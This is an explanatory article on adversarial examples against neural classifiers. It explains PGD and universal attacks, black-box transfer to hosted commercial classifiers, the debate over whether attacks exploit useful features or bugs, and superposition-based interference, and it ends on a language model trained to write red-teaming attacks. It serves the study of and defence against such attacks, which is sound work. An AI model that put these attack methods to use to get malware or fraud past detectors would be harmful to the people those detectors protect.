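# Using adversarial examples to find out what a neural classifier has learned and to anticipate attacks on it

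## Classifiers, features and adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, one classifier might label photographs "goose" or "wallet", and another might label emails "spam" or "not spam". An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or altered so that the classifier errs while the correct label stays the same. Security researchers study adversarial examples because an attacker can use them to get malware past a detector or a fraudster past a face check. Researchers also build them to find out what a model has learned, because an input that reliably produces a wrong answer carries information about what the classifier responds to.

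Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that barely visible changes to an image could make a deep neural network give a wrong answer that they had chosen. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, along with a way to make such images in a single step. By 2004, researchers had already shown the same weakness in linear spam filters, which are simpler models, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

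### From an input to an answer

To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, three for each pixel. That is a usual size for ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes behind many of the experiments on images. A neural network passes the list $x$ through layers of arithmetic and produces a shorter list $h$, its internal representation or embedding. The last layer holds a list of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the class's score, or logit:

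$$z_c = w_c^\top h$$

The class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer, $f(x)$.

A function called softmax turns logits into confidences that add up to 1. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become confidences of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, warns that softmax outputs are unreliable as estimates of the chance that an answer is right. Under attack they can be very inaccurate. One of the digit-reading networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

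Training a classifier requires a measure of its error, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the correct class, so a confidence of 67% gives a loss of 0.4 and a confidence of 1% gives 4.6. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each adjustable number changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input and raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so attacks take little computation for anyone who has a copy of the model.

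### What it means to rely on a feature

A feature is a property of the input that the classifier uses as evidence for or against a class. Stripes might be a feature for "zebra"; so might some pixel pattern that no person would notice or have a word for. (Networks can also represent more features than $h$ has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition.)

Anyone who claims that a classifier relies on stripes is predicting that its answers will get worse if the stripes are removed and nothing else is changed. Removing the stripes without changing anything else is hard, as a current dispute over image networks shows.

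Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one class with the texture of another and found that networks mostly classified the resulting images by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that this test measures which cue prevails when two conflict, and that a cue can prevail by being more conspicuous. They argue that a classifier relies on a cue to the extent that it loses accuracy when the cue is removed from an ordinary image. They therefore suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. Twenty human participants kept 76% of their accuracy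 on the shuffled images.

Shuffling might do more damage than smoothing, though. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimated the damage from each edit by how well a fixed set of handcrafted image measurements could still separate the classes, then compared edits that did similar damage. All five of its convolutional networks lost more accuracy to blurring than to distorted shape, which reverses the earlier conclusion. But the matching may not explain the whole reversal, because the study also replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the image. At the settings listed before any matching, the five networks already did slightly worse under blur, keeping 68% of their accuracy on average, against 72% under warping. The claim that a network relies on texture therefore describes a result under particular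 edits, and is hard to interpret without knowing which ones.

### The formal definition

Let $x$ be an input that the classifier gets right. A second input $x'$ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- $\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$: it lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original;
- $f(x') \ne f(x)$: the classifier's answer changes;
- the correct label of $x'$ is still the correct label of $x$.

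The subscript $p$ sets how distance is measured. With $p = \infty$, the most common choice for images, the distance is the largest change to any single number. A limit of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ then means that no colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, changes by more than 8. With $p = 2$, the distance is ordinary straight-line distance, which allows a large change to a few numbers if the rest stay the same.

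No general formula can check the label condition. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, state explicitly that the distance limit relies on the assumption that small changes leave the true class the same. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which the correct class is whichever block of input numbers has the largest sum, so they could recompute the label after every attack. For photographs, a person has to look at the altered image to check its label. An attack also does not have to be small. An altered piece of malware counts as an adversarial example if it still does its harm and the detector lets it through, however many bytes have changed.

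### Why small changes add up

A very simple classifier might have 100 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. An example that scores +0.3 is classified as A by a fairly comfortable margin.

If we now change every input by 0.05, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. But together the 100 changes lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, and the answer flips to B.

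Random changes of the same size do far less, because most of them cancel. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.05, a tenth of the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues give the worst-case shift as $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. It therefore grows in proportion to $n$, while the random shift grows only with the square root of $n$. At 10,000 inputs, the worst case is a hundred times the typical random shift.

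Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction that most hurt the classifier, raised the error rate to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise. A classifier still got 51% of digits right when noise made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes roughly sixteen times smaller brought accuracy to zero.

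Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. This claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The 100-input example therefore shows how tiny changes can accumulate, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

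### Projected gradient descent

In a linear classifier the weights give the worst direction outright. In a deep network the direction changes from place to place, so the attacker has to keep recomputing it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method, does this in small steps:

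1. Start from the original input $x$, or from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the current input.
3. Move every number by a small step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. If any number now sits more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
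5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $y$ for the correct label:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose a colour value starts at 120 and can change by at most 8, in steps of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient becomes negative, the value moves back down. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the same procedure with a single step of size $\varepsilon$. To aim at a chosen wrong class, the attacker replaces $y$ with that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Stevinson and colleagues use typical settings of 50 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ and five random starts.

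Random starts matter when probing a classifier with PGD, because a single run finds only one of the many attacks that work on an image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly equal but the end points were far apart, so each image had many different attacks of about the same strength.

An adversarial example may still exist when PGD fails to find one. Some defences distort the gradient so that it gives step 2 no useful direction, and Carlini and colleagues stress that an attacker may still find the harmful inputs another way.

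The best defence so far is adversarial training, which runs an attack like PGD during training and teaches the network to classify the altered inputs correctly. It helps a lot but doesn't solve the problem completely. Bunzel (2026) compared 186 such models with ordinary ones in *VanillaBench*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the most robust model classifies 75.28% of images correctly under a strong standard set of attacks at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

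### Threat models

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker can make, and the attacker's knowledge of and access to the classifier. Carlini and colleagues call for one even when nobody is worried about a real attacker, because without it the claim that a classifier is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker may replace the whole picture, since anyone could fool the classifier that way.

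NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Some black-box attackers see the classifier's confidences and can use them to estimate the gradient. Others see only the final label and must search along the boundary between classes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Someone probing their own classifier normally has white-box access and can run PGD directly.

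A targeted attack is meant to produce one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack is meant to produce any error. A universal attack is a single change that works on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such changes by going through 10,000 training images and, whenever the current change failed on an image, adding the smallest further change that made it succeed. A single faint pattern altered the answer on 78% to 94% of photographs that weren't used to make it, depending on the network.

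Those patterns also transferred between models. Across the six networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried, a pattern made for one changed between 39% and 74% of the others' answers. An attacker who cannot see inside a model can therefore train a substitute, attack that, and send the results to the real target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes black-box attacks of this general sort on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

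Gradient steps don't apply directly to text, because a word can't be changed by a hundredth the way a pixel can. The attacker instead swaps, inserts or deletes words or characters and has to keep the meaning intact. This makes it harder to guarantee that the correct label stays the same than with a faint pattern on a photograph.

### Why probe with attacks at all

People usually examine a classifier with a test set, a collection of labelled inputs not used in training. A test set provides an estimate of how often the classifier errs on similar inputs, which an attack cannot provide, but it shows only how the classifier treats features already in the data. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends this point to explanation tools that analyse a dataset. These tools cannot expose faults whose triggers are missing from the dataset,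 including trojans, which are faults someone planted on purpose. Constructing inputs from scratch removes this limit.

More test data of the same kind can still miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that fails once in a billion random cases with one that never fails. A million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

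Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that constructed inputs can reveal differences from human judgment even in adversarially trained classifiers. They used four such classifiers, with 71% to 80% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For each pair, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two classifiers confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a share of the resulting 1,008 pictures. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

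The "half" result is partly built into the experiment's design. The two classifiers disagree on every picture and the person must side with one of them, so the average over the pair has to be 50%. The experiment did find that none of the four classifiers did much better than the rest. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

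## What a successful attack says about a classifier's features

When a small change makes a classifier mistake a dog for a plane, there are several possible reasons. The change may have added something that is more common in pictures of planes, such as a slight blue tint, since planes usually appear against the sky. It may have exploited a quirk of this network that retraining would remove. Or it may have exploited the way the network packs many features into a short list of numbers, so that small nudges to unrelated features add up to a different answer. Studying the change would show something about what the classifier has learned about planes in the first case, but could easily mislead in the other two.

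### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks exploit patterns that are useful for telling the classes apart. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, whether or not a particular classifier uses it. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average, meaning that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. To find out whether it is also robust, they take the average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every input:

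$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

A useful but non-robust feature correlates positively with the correct label on ordinary inputs and negatively under attack. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not it is robust.

Their main experiment tests whether the changes made by an attack contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
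2. Pick a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always moving to the next class on the list.
3. Use PGD to make a small change that causes the classifier to answer with the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person it looks unchanged and mislabelled.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

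If the changes were meaningless, the new classifier should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. It got 63.3% right with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data. On a reduced version of ImageNet the figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

The 43.7% result is more informative, although it is lower. Under the fixed rule, every picture labelled "cat" might show a bird. A classifier that learned from the visible content would call birds cats and get almost everything wrong on the test. To score 43.7%, the classifier had to learn from the faint changes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

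Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if faint patterns carry real evidence, an explanation that shows only the ears and tails people recognise leaves out part of what the classifier uses.

### Objections to the experiment

The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019. One concern was that the attacks might have added some robust, visible features to the altered images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten provably robust features. A linear classifier trained on the random-target images using only those features got 23.5% of the ordinary test images right, so robust features could explain a good part of the 63.3%. With the fixed rule, the same method scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so this objection does not undermine the 43.7% result.

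*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a classifier can learn from wrong labels even without an attack. Wallace briefly trained a network to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to relabel all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on those unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one.

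In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepts the result but argues that one network copies useful features from another. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse on grass a frog. A second network that learns from this mistake will also associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs.

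*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives strong evidence against the idea that attacks always exploit useful features. Nakkiran changed the objective of PGD to find images that fooled one network but that ten others, trained the same way from different random starting weights, still classified correctly. These attacks fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. But they transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

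Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his attacks. The new classifier got only 2.5% of the ordinary test images right, against 23.7% with ordinary PGD under the same limit. It had learned to link the visible content to the shifted labels, which it gave 75.9% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this also weakens Wallace's explanation, because the labels in Nakkiran's set match the first network's answers just as well, yet a new network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images as the first one did.

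Nakkiran calls such attacks bugs and built a simple task to show how they can arise. The images are all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule classifies these images correctly even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But once a network had memorised the wrong labels, changing the pixels by 0.01 changed its output on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the training data. The data contains no brittle pattern for the network to learn, so its vulnerability must come from memorising noise.

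The original team replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also conceded a flaw in their definition that Goh (2019) had pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Combining a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its usefulness comes from the robust part. The fixed-rule experiment rules out this case in practice, because the new classifier would have learned the wrong class from the robust part.

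### How many attacks exploit bugs

Someone who has run PGD needs to know which of the two kinds of attack they have found. To measure this, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. They divided the distance each attack moved the copies' average output by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the attack moved the copies about as far as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means it worked only on the original network.

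The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.1. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since the scores form a continuous range.

| Largest change to any colour value | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not listed |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not listed |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not listed | 24.5% |
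| 32/255 | not listed | 3.5% |

On an ordinary network, the weakest attacks mostly exploit bugs, while attacks at the usual limit of 8/255 almost never do. The smallest change that works is therefore a poor probe for learning about features. Attacks on the adversarially trained network need much larger changes. Far fewer succeed at 8/255, but more than a third of those that do probably exploit bugs.

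Another test takes less compute because it doesn't require training any copies. Crawford and colleagues took adversarial images and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts that they had used in training. Ordinary PGD attacks still produced the target class 95.1% of the time, but attacks built by Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time. The network usually classified the images from Nakkiran's method correctly again. The test only makes sense for a network trained with such variations, and its result depends on how strong they are.

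A further experiment suggests that bugs and brittle features are separate weaknesses. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 1/255, it cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average straight-line distance needed to alter features of the data stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that distance to 1.61.

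### Interference between features

Neither bugs nor brittle patterns explain why a successful change has the particular form it does. Stevinson and colleagues offer an explanation based on superposition, where features outnumber dimensions. Each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$, and the embedding is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is: $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. To read feature $j$ back out, the network multiplies $h$ by $v_j$. If the directions have length 1, this gives

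$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activity. The sum is interference, the contribution of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $v_j$. Directions at right angles don't overlap, but a two-dimensional space has room for only two of them, so a network with more than two features in that space must have some interference. Ordinary inputs keep the total small because they activate few features at a time. An attacker can make it larger by activating many features in a combination that never occurs in ordinary data.

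In a linear network, it is possible to calculate the best attack exactly. Let $W_e$ be the weights that turn the input into the embedding, so that $h = W_e x$, and let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the weights that read out the correct class and the target class. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the embedding by $W_e\delta$, and raises the target's logit relative to the correct one by

$$(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$$

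For a change of fixed length, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the list of numbers that multiplies it. The best attack is therefore

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

This is Proposition 1 of the paper. It means the attacker should change each part of the input in proportion to how well its direction lines up with the move from the correct class to the target class. Parts unrelated to either class also change if their directions overlap with that move.

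### An example with four classes

Suppose a network must identify which of four classes has the most evidence, but its embedding has only two dimensions. It represents the classes with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and uses the same directions to compute their logits. An input with evidence of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 for the four classes has the embedding (0.6 − 0.2, 0.4 − 0.2) = (0.4, 0.2). The logits are 0.4, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.2, so the network correctly outputs class 1.

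To push the answer to class 2, we take the difference between the two directions, (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and multiply it by each class's direction. This gives −1, 1, 1 and −1. Adding 0.06 times this pattern has the following effect:

| Class | Evidence before | Logit before | Change | Evidence after | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.06 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
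| 3 | 0.20 | −0.40 | +0.06 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.06 | 0.14 | −0.32 |

The network now outputs class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. Half of the squared change falls on classes 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to whether class 1 has more evidence than class 2, but the attack needs to change them. A change of the same total length to classes 1 and 2 alone would move each by about 0.085 and leave class 1 ahead by 0.03.

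This attack shows only that evidence for class 3 counts against class 1 in this network, because the two directions happen to be opposite. It doesn't show that class 3 resembles class 2. Nothing in the task connects the classes, and a second training run could arrange the classes differently.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks PGD found in networks of this type with those the formula predicts. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions scored 0. When the embedding had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct label.

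### Why attacks transfer

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that networks trained on similar data learn similar brittle patterns, so a change that exploits a pattern in one network works on another. They tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also the most vulnerable to attacks transferred from the ResNet-50. Nakkiran's attacks fit the same trend, since they hardly transfer and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing.

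In the interference account, whether an attack transfers between two networks depends on the angles between the features within each network, not on the features' exact directions. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of the other's, these angles are the same, and the formula gives the same best attack for both.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how much the training data constrained this arrangement. When evidence for the different classes appeared independently, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When classes tended to appear in pairs, the networks arranged them more similarly, and 33% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a ring, with neighbours often active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

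Transfer is therefore limited evidence about features, because an attack that works on several networks may exploit either a useful pattern in the data or an arrangement that the networks share. Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, since it could come from memorised noise, as in Nakkiran's black and white images, or from interference specific to one training run.

### Interference in image classifiers

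Real networks are not linear, so Stevinson and colleagues used a less direct test on vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. For each successful attack, they measured how much it changed each class's logit. They then compared these changes with those expected from the overlaps between the class directions, leaving out the correct class and the target class.

On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the embedding had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10, the number of classes. Some agreement is unsurprising in two dimensions, because an attack has few directions to take. The network with the 2-dimensional embedding was also much less accurate, at 58.7% against 89.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

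A network can also become crowded without being deliberately narrowed. Increasing weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, made embeddings of 384 numbers vary in fewer directions. The number of directions needed to describe 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap between class directions therefore explains little about attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier with plenty of room. It may explain more on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 has to distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.42 at about the same ratio of classes to numbers.

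These tests cover only the last layer, and features could interfere in earlier layers as well. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for broader evidence in three experiments:

- They trained 30 small networks to squeeze 100 features through 20 units and then reconstruct them. The less often each feature was active, the more features the network packed in, and the easier it was to attack. The exception was a dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in opposite pairs.
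- They trained the same kind of network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks packed in fewer features. In a comparison of one robust and one ordinary network, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference on average.
- They took ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, and fitted sparse autoencoders to them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild an embedding from a small number of features. It did so more accurately for the more robust networks, which suggests that they had less superposition.

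The third experiment is weaker than the others because it measures superposition only indirectly. Gorton and Lewis could not think of a reason other than superposition why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct. But the result also fits the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial training makes a network drop its brittle features, since that would leave less to reconstruct.

In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 autoencoder features on average and a PGD attack activated 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by combining many small effects, but a single-step attack activated only 128.

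So far, the evidence shows that interference can cause adversarial examples. Neither paper shows what share of attacks on a typical image classifier interference explains. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but that they have not shown it to be necessary. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to test its effect.

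### Whether neurons with one job rule out interference

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenges the idea that networks mix unrelated features in their neurons, the individual units in each layer. It argues that this mixing, called superposition, is the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, an image network that is one of the standard examples. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

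Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons contribute to a language model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron was active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about a Gospel's author, but it contributed the name "John" both times.

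These findings are compatible with the interference account, because a neuron can have one clear function and still interfere with others. In the four-class example, four neurons could each hold the evidence for one class. The interference would arise at the next step, when the network adds their outputs together in an embedding of only two numbers.

The neuron studies also describe what happens on ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker searches for the worst combination. Many neurons can be active together even if each is easy to describe. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that one large language model kept its predictions nearly intact with only about 8% of the neurons in the parts it was using. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same standard to 23 models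 and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

There is more tension with Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. If InceptionV1 was hard to interpret because of its architecture, it provides less evidence that networks pack features together. If attacks showed that the improved version is as easy to fool as the original, superposition within its last layer of neurons could hardly be the main reason.

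### Why attacks on adversarially trained models look more like objects

Attacks on ordinary networks usually look like noise, while attacks on adversarially trained ones often contain recognisable shapes or textures of the target class. In 2017, Dong and colleagues used adversarial images to argue that neurons thought to detect objects were often responding to something else, and proposed a form of adversarial training to make neurons easier to interpret. In 2020, Jalwana and colleagues designed an attack to explain networks rather than fool them. Accumulating changes over many steps produced visible features of the target class, even from networks without adversarial training.

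Ilyas and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for a simple case in which the two classes are clouds of points with the same spread, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If the inputs vary independently, the best ordinary classifier gives each input a weight equal to its component of $\mu$ divided by its variance. It therefore puts a large weight on a tiny difference between the classes if that difference is very consistent.

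For example, suppose one input is a large, visible difference between the classes, with an average of 1 and a variance of 1. Another is a faint difference, with an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Each average is one standard deviation from zero, so the inputs are equally useful. The classifier gives the visible input a weight of 1 and the faint input a weight of 10. PGD follows the gradient, so an attack limited by straight-line distance changes the faint input ten times as much as the visible one, and the result looks like noise.

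Adversarial training has the same effect as increasing the variances, with the smallest increasing most in proportion. In the theorem's formula, a strength parameter $\lambda$ falls as the permitted attack grows:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

Here $\Sigma$ holds the true variances, $\Sigma_r$ holds the variances that the robust classifier behaves as if it had learned, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 1$, the two variances in $\Sigma_r$ are about 2.62 and 1.11, and the weights become 0.38 and 0.09. An attack now changes the visible input about four times as much as the faint one. The cosine similarity between the gradient and the real difference between the classes rises from 0.20 to 0.99.

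Attacks on robust networks also have to be larger, so they can more easily form something visible. Crawford and colleagues found that altering features of the data took an average change of about 3/255 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 13/255 for an adversarially trained one.

Adversarial training changes which features a network uses, so an attack on a robust network is evidence about that network's features but not about an ordinary network's. Even in a robust network, a recognisable shape produced by the attack may be only part of the reason for the error, and Reznik and colleagues found that the network's agreement with people is far from complete.

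But an attack that looks like noise can still use a meaningful pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some brittle features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but occur together with patterns that people recognise. For example, a network might detect fur partly through a fine pattern of pixels that occurs with fur in ordinary photographs. An attack that added only that pattern would look like noise.

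### When an attack reveals a feature that people can describe

The first step is to check whether the attack exploits more than a quirk of one network. The most direct test is to retrain the network several times and try the attack on each copy. Random flips and crops are a quicker test. An attack that fails both tests probably exploits such a quirk. It still matters for security because it causes a real error, but people could learn little about what distinguishes the classes from how the altered image looks.

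If the attack works on the retrained copies, a prober can repeat the relabelling experiment with many attacks of the same kind. If a new classifier trained on these attacks, with targets set by a fixed rule, does well on ordinary images, the result shows that the attacks contain real evidence about the classes, but not what that evidence is. The classifier that scored 43.7%, for example, had learned to recognise cats from changes that nobody could describe.

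Interference makes the change even harder to describe, because its parts may have no common meaning. When they have none, the explanation lies in the network's weights. A list of the four directions completely explains the attack on the four-class network, but no description of the altered evidence would. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference could also account for the relabelling result, since an attack might activate combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

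A person can describe the feature an attack exploits only if they can name the change the attack makes and reproduce it by other means. If an attack seems to push a classifier towards "plane" by adding blue sky, then adding blue sky to new photographs by ordinary means should also push it towards "plane", and removing the sky from photographs of planes should make it less confident. Faint pixel changes can rarely be tested this way because people can't name what changed. Feature-level attacks are designed to make visible changes that people can test.

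## Generating a varied set of attacks and measuring its variety

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a thin, left-leaning 5 as a 6. The thin stroke, the lean, or the two together may have caused the error, and a hundred more thin, left-leaning 5s wouldn't show which. To find out, the tester also needs thick 5s that lean left and thin 5s that are upright, and a record of which ones the classifier gets right. Attack methods rarely produce such a set unless someone designs them to.

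### Why repeated runs return near-copies

PGD raises the loss on one image, and its objective doesn't reward a second run for finding a different weakness. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that search algorithms tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, even with the usual techniques for keeping them varied. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, also report that earlier methods for universal attacks produced very similar patterns on every run, even from a different starting point or with the training images in a different order.

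Training can also make an attacker's initially varied attacks more alike. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured this in a language model that learns to write attacks. In one run, the average distance between attacks with the same goal was 98% of its pre-training level after 9 training updates and 64% after 24.

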